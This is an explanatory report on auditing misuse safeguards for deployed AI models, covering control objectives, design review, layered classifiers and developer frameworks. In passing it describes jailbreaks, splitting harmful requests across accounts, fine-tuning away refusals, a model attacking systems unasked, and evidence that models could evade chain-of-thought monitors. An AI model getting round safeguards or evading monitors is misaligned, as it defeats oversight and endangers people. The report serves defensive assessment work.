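# Assessing safeguards on deployed AI models for purpose, design and operating effectiveness

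## What safeguards do deployed AI models have, and what does it mean to assess them?

A safeguard on a deployed AI model is a measure the developer adds to prevent, detect or limit harm from the model's use or behaviour. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models as hosted services, on computers the developer controls. Users reach the models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests. Every request and answer passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can place checks at several points. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can run it elsewhere, and the developer can no longer place checks at most of those points.

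Assessing a safeguard means gathering evidence on three questions. The first, fitness for purpose, is whether the risk would fall far enough if the safeguard met its stated goal. The second, design effectiveness, is whether the safeguard would meet that goal if it worked as specified. The third, operating effectiveness, is whether it worked as designed, on everything it should have covered, throughout a stated period. These questions need separate answers because a safeguard can do well on any two and fail on the other.

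### One harmful request

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer) for a hospital's remote-access system.

An input classifier checks the text first. A classifier is a model that scores inputs or outputs for a type of content and triggers blocking or review when the score passes a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes two common ways of building one. A developer can prompt a general language model with a plain question, such as whether the text contains harmful content. This is quick to set up, but the computing and delay it adds grow with the number of requests. Or the developer can train a model for the task, which takes longer to build but usually needs less computing to run. With either method, lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful cases that the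 classifier catches. It also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the classifier wrongly flags, so the hospital's own security staff may find their questions blocked.

A request that gets past the classifier reaches the model, which has itself been trained to refuse harmful requests. After initial training on a large body of text, developers train the model further on examples of suitable refusals and reward the answers preferred by human raters or by an AI system applying written principles. A model with this training will usually decline the hospital request if the user puts it bluntly. The Forum concedes that current methods change surface behaviour and leave the underlying capability intact. A jailbreak, a prompt worded to get round the safeguards, may still get the model to produce the exploit by rephrasing the request or breaking it into steps. A user with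 permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) can sometimes undo the refusals with a few dozen examples.

While the model generates its answer, a very simple classifier called a probe can score the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. A probe adds almost no delay and may detect something harmful even when the question and answer both look innocent. But developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of the model. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind, aimed at cyber abuse, with GPT-5.6. An output classifier then scores the answer itself and can stop it partway through if the classifier is fast enough.

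If the exploit gets out anyway, the developer can still review what happened. Developers keep logs and search them for patterns that the real-time checks missed, such as a user who asked for the exploit in a dozen harmless-looking pieces. People may also read the conversations that automated systems flag. They judge ambiguous cases better than classifiers do, but they are slow, and having them read conversations raises privacy questions. Developers use the findings for account enforcement, which may mean ending the session, disabling the account or, in severe cases, going to the police. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of an OpenAI post, also lists banning the same user's other accounts and trying to stop new ones. Those steps matter because a classifier that scores one conversation at a time cannot connect a request spread over five accounts.

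All this assumes an ordinary user. Access tiers change what an account can do, and some developers exempt vetted users from some safeguards. The Forum gives the example of a verified medical researcher working on vaccines, who gets a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. OpenAI uses the same arrangement for cyber work with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level, able, with the right tools, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it first to organisations in an access programme called Daybreak, then to paying customers and API developers. It reserved the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and warned that the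 safeguards might flag legitimate work by mistake. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that exploit creation, which the hospital's attacker wants, was blocked at launch, with wider access planned for trusted Daybreak users.

What is permitted and what is blocked also differ between models. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, except that it began to permit searching source code for vulnerabilities at every access level. It still blocked searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities, which attackers do more. An assessor therefore has to establish which rules applied to a given account and model before judging whether a safeguard worked.

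Models that act on their own, running code or calling other software, need another kind of safeguard. Developers confine them to a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), limit their permissions or require a person's approval for certain steps. The threat may be the model's own behaviour rather than a malicious user, though classifiers and probes can guard against both.

### The auditor's vocabulary

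Financial auditors call a measure of this sort a control, and they judge it against a control objective. *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over its accounts, defines a control objective as a specific target against which to evaluate whether controls are effective. The standard is issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. For a safeguard on an AI model, a usable control objective is a testable statement of what the safeguard must achieve, against whom, and on which traffic. "Block at least 95 per cent of requests for working exploits from unvetted users, on every product" comes much closer to this than "Prevent cyber misuse", which doesn't specify a measurable result, the users or the traffic.

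Under AS 2201, the auditor tests design effectiveness by determining whether the company's controls, if operated as prescribed by competent and authorised people, satisfy its control objectives and can prevent or detect material errors or fraud in the accounts. The auditor tests operating effectiveness by determining whether a control is operating as designed and whether the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would not meet its objective even if it operated as designed. If the design is sound but the control fails to run as intended, or the person carrying it out lacks the authority or skill to do it properly, the auditor reports a deficiency in operation.

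AS 2201 has no separate heading for fitness for purpose, but its definition of design effectiveness covers part of it, since controls must be able to stop errors that matter as well as meet their objectives. This causes little trouble in a financial audit because everyone knows roughly what the controls should achieve, which is accounts free of serious misstatement. Nobody has set an equivalent goal for AI models. The developer usually decides how much misuse is tolerable and also writes the objective, so it makes sense to examine the objective separately.

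The PCAOB also distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an error or fraud, from detective controls, which find it after it happens. Refusals and real-time classifiers are preventive, and log review is detective. The analogy is imperfect because a company can correct a wrong entry before it publishes its accounts, whereas a developer that finds a leaked exploit in last week's logs can close the user's account but cannot take the exploit back.

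When a company runs payroll or data storage for others, its customers and their auditors want evidence about its controls, usually in the form of a standard report. *ISAE 3402* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022), which reproduces the international standard for this work, describes two types of report. In a type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether, at a specified date, the company had described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably. In a type 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the same matters over a whole period, and on whether the controls operated effectively throughout it. A type 2 report also describes the auditor's tests and their results.

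ISAE 3402 concerns controls that bear on customers' financial reporting. Technology companies more often commission a SOC 2 report, one of the examinations in the *System and Organization Controls* suite from the American accountants' professional body, the AICPA. SOC 2 reports come in the same two types, but the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists different criteria for them: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. AI developers already hold such certifications. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that assurance extends beyond narrow technical claims to the developers' organisational controls or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. A clean SOC 2 report is weak evidence about misuse safeguards because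 none of its five criteria is aimed at whether a model gives an unknown user an exploit.

The distinction between the two types also applies to those safeguards. A document that a developer publishes on launch day can describe the safeguards and report tests of them, so it covers roughly what a type 1 report covers, though it may not include an auditor's opinion. It cannot show how the safeguards operated over months of general use, because the model has only just been released.

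Auditors also state how much confidence a conclusion carries. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the IAASB, the board that writes international assurance standards, provides for two degrees. For reasonable assurance, the higher degree, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as that the classifier ran on all API traffic from January to June. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a greater risk of being wrong, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests the claim is materially false. Neither degree guarantees that the conclusion is correct. The degree of assurance does not depend on the type of report. A type 1 report under ISAE 3402 always gives reasonable assurance, but about a narrower matter than a type 2 report covers.

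### A second signature and a classifier

The three questions can have different answers for the same control. Suppose a company requires a second signature on payments to stop its staff from paying themselves through false invoices.

A control can be well designed and operate effectively but have the wrong purpose. The company sets the objective that two authorised people approve every payment above $10,000. The payment software enforces this, and every payment above that amount that year carries two signatures. Meanwhile, a clerk pays himself $9,000 at a time. The control fully meets its objective but leaves most of the risk uncovered, because the objective excludes smaller payments.

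Now suppose the objective covers every payment and requires a real check of each invoice, but the procedure gives the second signatory only a batch total. She signs each batch on time, as the procedure prescribes, but she cannot tell from the total whether one of the invoices is false. This is a deficiency in design, so more diligence on her part would not fix it.

In the remaining case, the signatory does receive the invoices for every payment, and the procedure is sound. In August she goes on leave and lends her login to the clerk who prepares the payments. The written control is the same as in July, but it does not operate for three weeks. A type 1 report dated 30 June would have been correct but would not have revealed this.

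The same exercise works for a classifier meant to keep exploits from unvetted users. Suppose the developer's objective is to block 95 per cent of single messages that ask for a working exploit, and the classifier does so all year on all traffic. If the attackers the developer is worried about split their requests into small steps, as the Frontier Model Forum notes that malicious users can, the purpose was too narrow. If the objective instead covers exploits however the user obtains them, but the classifier still scores one message at a time, the same weakness is a failure of design. A developer could therefore turn a design failure into a clean result by narrowing the objective, unless somebody examines the objective as well. A failure of operation would occur if the classifier scored whole conversations with enough recall to meet the broad objective, but an engineer launched a new product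 without connecting it to the classifier, leaving requests through that product unscored for eleven days.

A single failure is harder to interpret for a classifier than for a signature requirement. A payment with only one signature deviates from the procedure, but a missed exploit request may not be a deviation, because a classifier designed to catch 95 per cent of such requests is expected to miss one in twenty. A miss could also mean that the classifier's recall was too low from the start, or that the request never reached it. An assessor can distinguish these cases only with records of what ran and what score it gave. Under AS 2201, an auditor cannot infer that a control is effective from an absence of misstatements and has to test the control directly. An absence of known break-ins is equally poor evidence that a safeguard works, particularly when nobody outside the developer can see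 the attempts.

Refusal training, classifiers and probes are learned controls, meaning their behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. This makes any such assessment difficult in two ways. First, nobody can read a classifier's weights the way an auditor can read the payment procedure and see that a batch total is not enough, so evidence about the classifier's design has to come largely from testing it. Second, learned controls change whenever the developer updates the model or retrains a classifier, so a finding about last month's version may no longer describe the one in service.

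## What is the safeguard for, and is that purpose stated well enough to test?

To turn a broad aim, such as preventing biological misuse, into a control objective, a developer must decide what harm the safeguard should prevent, who might cause it, with what resources and by what route. Security specialists call these decisions a threat model. The developer must also decide which traffic the safeguard has to cover and how much remaining risk to accept.

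### From a harm to a target

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes these decisions for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In this one, the actor is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. A misuse attempt is one in which the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. These definitions exclude trained specialists as well as curious users who type a single alarming question. Excluding specialists needs its own defence, so the safety case includes the claim that the model adds no risk of this kind except by helping novices along that route. If the model also helps trained biologists cause such harm, the claim is false, and the safeguard's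 purpose is too narrow even if it stops every novice.

What counts as a safeguard failure depends on the route to harm. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards that the company switched on, as a precaution, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was concerned about people with a basic technical education who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Biosecurity experts told the company that such projects take a long time, demand skill and often fail, so a model would help mostly through repeated exchanges. Anthropic therefore aimed the safeguards at universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past the safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain. The safeguards often also withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, but Anthropic did not design them to do so. Under this threat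 model, the safeguards fail if someone finds a reusable method that opens up weeks of expert help, but not if the model merely reveals a formula.

Acceptable risk is harder to define. Clymer and colleagues set a threshold for expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The developer estimates the risk without the model and the risk with the safeguarded model, then checks that the difference is below the threshold.

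An example with invented figures shows how this produces a target. Suppose ten novices a year make a serious attempt, each success would kill 1,000 people, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds without AI. Expected deaths are 10 × 0.001 × 1,000, or 10 a year. If the unprotected model raises the success rate to ten in 1,000, expected deaths rise to 100 a year, so the model adds 90. A developer that sets T at 10 additional deaths a year needs safeguards that hold the success rate to two in 1,000, which means removing 80 of the 90 added deaths, or about 89 per cent.

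That differs from a classifier with 89 per cent recall, because a blocked attacker can rephrase and try again. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by estimating how long a novice would need to get round the safeguards and how many novices would persist that long. Their inputs come partly from expert surveys, and nobody has observed enough attacks of this kind to check them, so the estimates could be badly wrong. Still, a critic who thinks ten attempts a year is too low can change that number and recalculate the target, which isn't possible when the purpose is stated only as "prevent biological misuse".

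### Five steps from the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lays out a five-step process for developers in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It based the process on its own tests of developers' safeguards.

The first step is to state the requirements, which a developer can derive from its usage policy by turning rules for users into requirements for the safeguards. In the Institute's example, the rule that users may not use the model for malicious cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from being able to do so. A user who launches an attack breaks the usage policy without the developer having failed at anything, but under the requirement the same attack counts against the safeguards. The Institute adds that a developer should name the threat actors it has considered and any assumptions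 it makes.

Even so, the example sentence is incomplete as a control objective. Read literally, it counts one success by one expert as a failure, a standard no safeguard in use could meet, while a more generous reading sets no limit at all. The AI Security Institute addressed this gap in a later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, by asking what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk. It offers the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the Institute, as one possible answer.

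Next, the developer lists its planned safeguards. Some limit what a person with access can get out of the system, some keep people from getting access, and some keep the others effective over time. The developer then gathers evidence that these are sufficient, using red teaming, tests on fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks. The AI Security Institute wants third parties either to collect this evidence or to review it. The developer then plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that passed at launch. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. None of these steps would correct an error in the requirements. If the requirements describe the wrong attacker, even thorough red teaming and monthly reassessment would only show whether the safeguards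 stop that attacker.

### Would an auditor accept the wording?

Under ISAE 3000, the assurance standard from the last section, auditors can go ahead with an engagement only if the criteria are suitable. Ciferi's online guide to the standard lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. Relevant criteria help the report's readers make decisions, and complete criteria omit no factor that matters. Reliable criteria allow reasonably consistent evaluation. Neutral criteria lead to conclusions free from bias, and understandable criteria do not invite significantly different readings. The people who will use the report must also be able to see the criteria.

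Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard required safeguards to make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". This requirement is plainly relevant, but it is hard to apply reliably. Anthropic broke it down into seven criteria, including threat modelling, layered defences, monitoring and rapid repair of jailbreaks. The red-teaming criterion requires a demonstration that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe. If a red-teamer gets such information in two sessions out of five, assessors might disagree about whether that is consistent, and the text provides no way to decide.

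Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that the criterion sets no hours of testing, level of access or pass mark, explaining that a principled pass mark would depend on how well the company monitors for jailbreaks and how fast it fixes them. This reasoning has some merit, since a jailbreak that lasts a day does less damage than one that lasts six months. But it leaves Anthropic free to choose the pass mark after seeing the results, which makes the criterion less neutral. The monitoring criterion partly remedies this by requiring Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk. An assessor would do better to ask for that specification and test against it than to argue about the word "robust".

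The same red-teaming criterion measures harm "relative to other available tools". If a competitor releases a poorly guarded model, a leak from Claude adds less to what attackers can already get, so unchanged safeguards pass more easily. OpenAI's threshold for dangerous biological capability avoids this drift by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021.

The seven criteria are also incomplete, because none limits how many legitimate users the safeguards may turn away. Anthropic promised to reduce such refusals and to exempt vetted users from some classifiers, but a safeguard that refused every question about biology could have met the standard. The public could not see all of the criteria either, because Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging attempts at misuse.

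The ASL-3 wording comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, took effect in February 2026. It introduced published safety goals and Risk Reports that quantify risk across all deployed models. Quantified risk should be easier to test than robustness, provided Anthropic also states how much risk is too much. Three more versions had appeared by 26 May, the last of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Another fixed an understandability problem, after readers pointed out that a threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress could refer either to the capabilities of AI systems or to the productivity of researchers. Five versions of the policy were in force between January and June 2026, so an auditor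 covering that period would have to state which one they used for each part of it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the harm and the actor fairly precisely. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The biological threshold concerns novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Once a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review on a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that the sections on safeguards state no level of assurance and so commit OpenAI to little. Neutrality is also weak, because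 an internal advisory group recommends which safeguards are enough and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. For the "Critical" level, the 2025 text set no safeguard standard and required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified one. OpenAI has now placed Astra at that level, so an assessor of Astra's safeguards needs whatever standard the company has written since.

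OpenAI also wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new laws. On publishing it in May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The newer document requires residual risk to fall within "acceptable levels", again without a figure. More usefully for an auditor, it requires OpenAI to document why it finds the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning may stop holding. Its definition of harm is also much broader than the Preparedness Framework's, covering single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet this definition but not the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, so an assessment has to name the document it applies.

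Google DeepMind's wording is more promising. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes version 3.0 of the company's framework. A model reaches the first level for these weapons if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" in reference scenarios enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This specifies an actor, a baseline and a measure of harm, although the quoted wording puts no figure on either the resources or the harm. As a capability threshold, it can only define when a model becomes dangerous enough to need safeguards, not how well those safeguards must work.

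### Listed but not promised

METR found measures to limit misuse of deployed models in all twelve company policies it compared. Most of these measures are hard to hold a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic came highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The median for risk treatment, which includes safeguards, was 21 per cent.

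The companies tended to commit to "developing" safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, such as pausing development. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing two thresholds, so that once a model reaches a stated level of danger, its safeguards must reach a stated level of performance. An auditor could test a commitment like that, but could hardly fail a company for not running a classifier it had only promised to develop.

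The study scored written commitments, not the quality of the safeguards, and a company may do more or less than it promises. It also predates Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's second framework. The lack of specific promises partly reflects how little is known about which safeguards work best. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists the industry's options without identifying an ideal combination, because measuring how well they resist new attacks is still a research problem.

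### Rewriting "prevent biological misuse"

An objective for this aim can use the actor Clymer and colleagues describe, a novice with less than $30,000. It also has to specify how long the novice keeps trying, since a safeguard that withstands an afternoon of attempts may fail within a month.

A safeguard's objective needs to specify the traffic it covers by deployment as well as by model. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends judging adequacy separately for each major deployment, since safeguards differ between platforms and access tiers. The objective also needs to state the time period it covers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a tracker of how models respond to biology requests, and scores on it changed from one day to the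 next.

To measure success, experts can write requests that represent the steps toward obtaining a weapon. Clymer and colleagues suggest grading each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

The objective should also cover refusals of legitimate users, because otherwise a developer could pass by refusing everything. SecureBio gives the example of a graduate student troubleshooting PCR, a standard method of copying DNA, and notes that misuse can draw on the same methods as vaccine production. Suppose a model handles five million legitimate biology conversations a month and 50 harmful ones. A classifier with 95 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would catch about 48 of the harmful conversations and block 5,000 legitimate ones, so about 99 in every 100 blocked conversations would be innocent. Whether that is acceptable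 depends on the harm. The GovAI report recommends that developers publish false positive rates on harmless prompts. Those rates depend heavily on which prompts are chosen, since a classifier that never blocks questions about photosynthesis homework may still block half of those about vaccine research.

With figures invented for illustration, the objective could read:

> From 1 January to 30 June, on every product and cloud platform where an unvetted account can reach the model, a novice with less than $30,000 who spends four weeks trying to get round the safeguards scores at most 0.1 on average on the expert-written requests. On the same traffic, the safeguards refuse at most one in 1,000 legitimate biology conversations, and at most one in 100 of those about pathogens or vaccines.

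An assessor could find that a safeguard failed to meet this objective. The limit of 0.1 still needs to be justified. In the earlier calculation, the developer could tolerate about a ninth of the added deaths. Allowing a tenth of the help therefore looks about right, but only if deaths rise in proportion to help. They may not if one crucial answer is worth more than all the rest. Vetted researchers would need a separate objective, with closer monitoring or other measures to make up for their looser safeguards.

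### Who decides what the safeguard is for?

An audit against Anthropic's own policy would not have questioned the aim of its classifiers. The ASL-3 threshold covered four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic at first trained its real-time classifiers to block only biological ones. An auditor who tested the classifiers only against that stated scope could have given them a clean opinion without asking about nerve agents. Anthropic disclosed the limit and was considering an extension, but someone who read only the auditor's opinion would not have learned of the gap.

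OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework but dropped the category from the second because the risks did not meet the company's criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that society as a whole has to deal with much of the problem but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. A closely related category, harmful manipulation, appears in the May 2026 framework that OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements. Outside rules can evidently widen a developer's stated aims. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and has set no measurable levels for it, so an auditor would have little to test.

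A developer can also change a criterion after missing it. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of capability evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. That explanation may well be right. The miss was noticed only because the original rule was precise. But if a company can rewrite its own rule after breaking it, somebody else needs to judge whether the new rule is good enough.

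Outside standards have been slow to arrive. NIST, the US standards agency, published a first draft of its guidance on misuse in 2024 and a second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025, again for comment. CDT (2025), a US civil liberties group, responded that no single document could cover every risk and that developers should not stop work on a risk because the guidance omits it. In August 2026 a working group described by NTI (2026), a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, was still trying to make the results of biological evaluations comparable. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that when Anthropic released its Fable model to the public, officials who feared that people could get round its safeguards had no established process to turn to and passed on their concerns informally.

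Much of the delay comes from trying to specify the content of safeguards, which changes every few months. An outside body could instead require every objective to state its actor, traffic, period, success measure and limit on wrongful refusals. It could also publish a minimum list of harms to cover. A new jailbreak would not make these requirements obsolete. They would have revealed that "sufficiently minimize" lacks a figure, and a list that included chemical weapons would have revealed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers. The requirements would not settle whether ten additional expected deaths a year is tolerable. An auditor has no special competence to decide that, and a developer that profits from the model has an interest in the answer.

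## Could the safeguards do the job if every part worked as planned?

In a design review, the reviewer assumes that every safeguard runs as specified and assesses whether the safeguards together would meet the control objective. The reviewer can do much of this before launch, using design documents and test results.

### Mapping the routes to harm

Gomez and colleagues borrow a method from internal auditing. The auditor starts from a single risk, such as outsiders using a model's cyber capabilities for a catastrophic attack, and maps the pathways that could lead to it. The auditor then breaks each pathway into a risk chain, the sequence of steps that leads to harm, and marks the control points where something could interrupt the chain. Each control point is a candidate "auditable unit", an area an audit could examine on its own.

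For the cyber risk, Gomez and colleagues give five examples: the pre-release evaluation of the model's hacking ability, the safety classifier, monitoring after release, incident response, and the process for deciding whether to deploy. The evaluation and the deployment decision happen before any user sends a request. If the evaluation misses a dangerous ability, the developer may never switch on the classifier meant to contain it.

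The table applies the method to the exploit example. It assumes a hypothetical developer that vets some customers, sells fine-tuning, and runs its classifiers on its own app and API.

| Route to a working exploit | Controls on the route | Reviewer's note |
|---|---|---|
| An unvetted user asks for it in one conversation | Input classifier, refusal training, output classifier, log review | Several layers, which may share a blind spot |
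| The user spreads the request over five accounts | Log review, if it links accounts | The classifiers receive only harmless-looking pieces |
| A thief uses a vetted customer's API key | Account monitoring | Vetted accounts bypass the classifiers |
| A customer fine-tunes the refusals away | Screening of training data, output classifier | Refusal training no longer counts as a layer |
| A user reaches the model through a partner's cloud service | Refusal training only | The classifiers run only on the developer's own products |
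| The model attacks a system unasked during a permitted task | None | Checks on the user's request cannot help, because the request is innocent |

The last row has no control, which is a deficiency in design under the auditors' definition. A sandbox might fix it, but better classifier recall would not. Developers now plan for this route. OpenAI, for example, wants its safeguards for models like Astra to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as malicious users. The cloud row is nearly as bad, since it relies on refusals that a jailbreak can bypass.

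Once the map is complete, the reviewer needs evidence of how well the controls perform. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between testing safeguards individually and testing them in combination. Individual tests find a weak component earlier and locate it more precisely. Combined tests better reflect the deployed system and can reveal weaknesses in how components work together, even when each works properly alone. The Forum also suggests System-Theoretic Process Analysis, an engineering method for finding hazards in the way components interact, though few developers use it yet.

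### Layers that miss the same requests

The number of layers in a design can be a misleading guide to how well it would work, though developers often cite it in the design's defence. Suppose a developer tests its input classifier, refusal training and output classifier separately on the same 1,000 harmful requests, and each misses 10 per cent.

If the misses are independent, the share of requests that gets past all three layers is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, which is 1 request in 1,000. If requests that pass the first layer instead pass each later layer half the time, the share is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent, which is 25 requests in 1,000.

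Testing each safeguard separately could give the same results in both cases. In the second case, the input classifier misses 100 requests and refusal training misses 50 of those. If refusal training also misses 50 of the 900 that the classifier caught, it misses 100 of the 1,000 in total, or 10 per cent, as before. The developer could not tell from the separate scores that its combined miss rate is 25 times what it had calculated.

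The layers are likely to miss many of the same requests. All three may rest on language models trained on similar text, so a request in an obscure language or an unusual code may confuse them all. A developer may also generate the training examples for both classifiers from the same written rules, so that both inherit any gap in the rules. Attackers increase the overlap by reusing the wordings that get through. Adding another classifier of the same kind therefore helps less than its own score suggests. In the example, a fourth layer that misses half of what reaches it cuts the total miss rate from 2.5 to 1.25 per cent, whereas an independent one would cut it to 0.25 per cent. An identity check or a review of the account's history is more likely to fail on different requests.

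When the threat is misconduct by the model itself, a monitor may depend on the model it is checking. OpenAI monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* warns that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade them, so it doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted. But it is enough to show that a reviewer shouldn't multiply the monitor's miss rate by the model's rate of misconduct as if the two were independent.

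It is better to test each layer on the requests that got past the one before it. This needs a large test set. Of 1,000 harmful requests in the example, only 100 reach the second layer, and between 10 and 50 reach the third. If the developer started with 100 requests, it would expect 0.1 to get through all the layers in the independent case and 2.5 in the other case, so a result of zero would hardly distinguish the two.

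### A hundred harmful exchanges in a hundred million

When harmful requests are rare, most flags are false, as in the earlier biology example, and the false flags can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a service handles 100 million exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier with 95 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would flag 95 of the harmful exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

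If a reviewer can judge 200 flags a day, the developer needs about 500 reviewers, and each would see a real case roughly once every five working days. Reviewers could easily start dismissing flags out of habit. If the developer employs 20 reviewers, they can judge 4,000 flags a day, or 4 per cent of the total. If they picked flags at random, they would find about four of the 95 real cases. This part of the design would then find about 4 per cent of the harm, even though the classifier and every reviewer met their specifications.

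The developer could add a second-stage filter, a slower and more expensive model that scores only the flagged exchanges. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones. About 86 true flags and 1,000 false ones remain, so about one flag in 13 is real and six reviewers can read them all. Overall recall falls from 95 to about 86 per cent, but that is a good trade when the alternative is to leave 96 per cent of the flags unread.

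But the 1 per cent has to come from a test on exchanges that the first classifier flagged. The harmless conversations that the filter scores will be those of virologists, security engineers and novelists, not ordinary homework and recipes. The first classifier flagged these conversations by mistake, and the filter may do the same. If it keeps 20 per cent of these false flags, 20,000 remain and the developer needs about 100 reviewers. Overlapping errors can therefore make the estimates badly wrong for harmless traffic as well as for attacks.

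The number of flags is also a poor measure of the amount of misuse. The reviewers' queue would be almost the same length with ten harmful exchanges a day as with 1,000, because nearly all the flags are false.

Developers also act on flags automatically, and they can make a false flag less disruptive for the user. As Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains, when a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. A student with an innocent question still has a capable model to answer it. This makes a high false positive rate easier to tolerate, provided the weaker model cannot give an attacker much help, which a design review would also have to check.

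### Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a rare public example of a complete design argument. It covers the safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that nobody could make a well-grounded numerical estimate of the risk. It therefore interpreted its own standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals acquire and use such weapons, and to place significant obstacles to each.

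The plan starts with refusal training and real-time classifiers on inputs and outputs. Slower classifiers search past traffic for jailbreaks that got through. Anthropic exempts some manually vetted customers from the real-time classifiers. It offers outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and pays contractors to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen keys. When it learns of a jailbreak, it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, but fixing a deeper flaw might take weeks or months.

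The argument that the remaining risk is low covers seven routes an attacker could take. Anthropic considers the most likely to be a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search. It expected such a jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, usually with some loss of quality in the answers. It judges the other six routes unlikely: discovering a jailbreak alone, buying one, abusing a vetted customer's access, stealing the model's weights, using a copy that somebody else stole, and piecing together help from questions that seem innocent.

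The report gives reasons for that estimate, including the difficulty of finding jailbreaks and the speed of repair, but no calculation. If each public jailbreak lasted five days before Anthropic fixed it, a new one would have to appear every 50 days for one to be available one day in ten, or every 25 days for one day in five. An assessor with access to the company's jailbreak records could check whether these figures are realistic.

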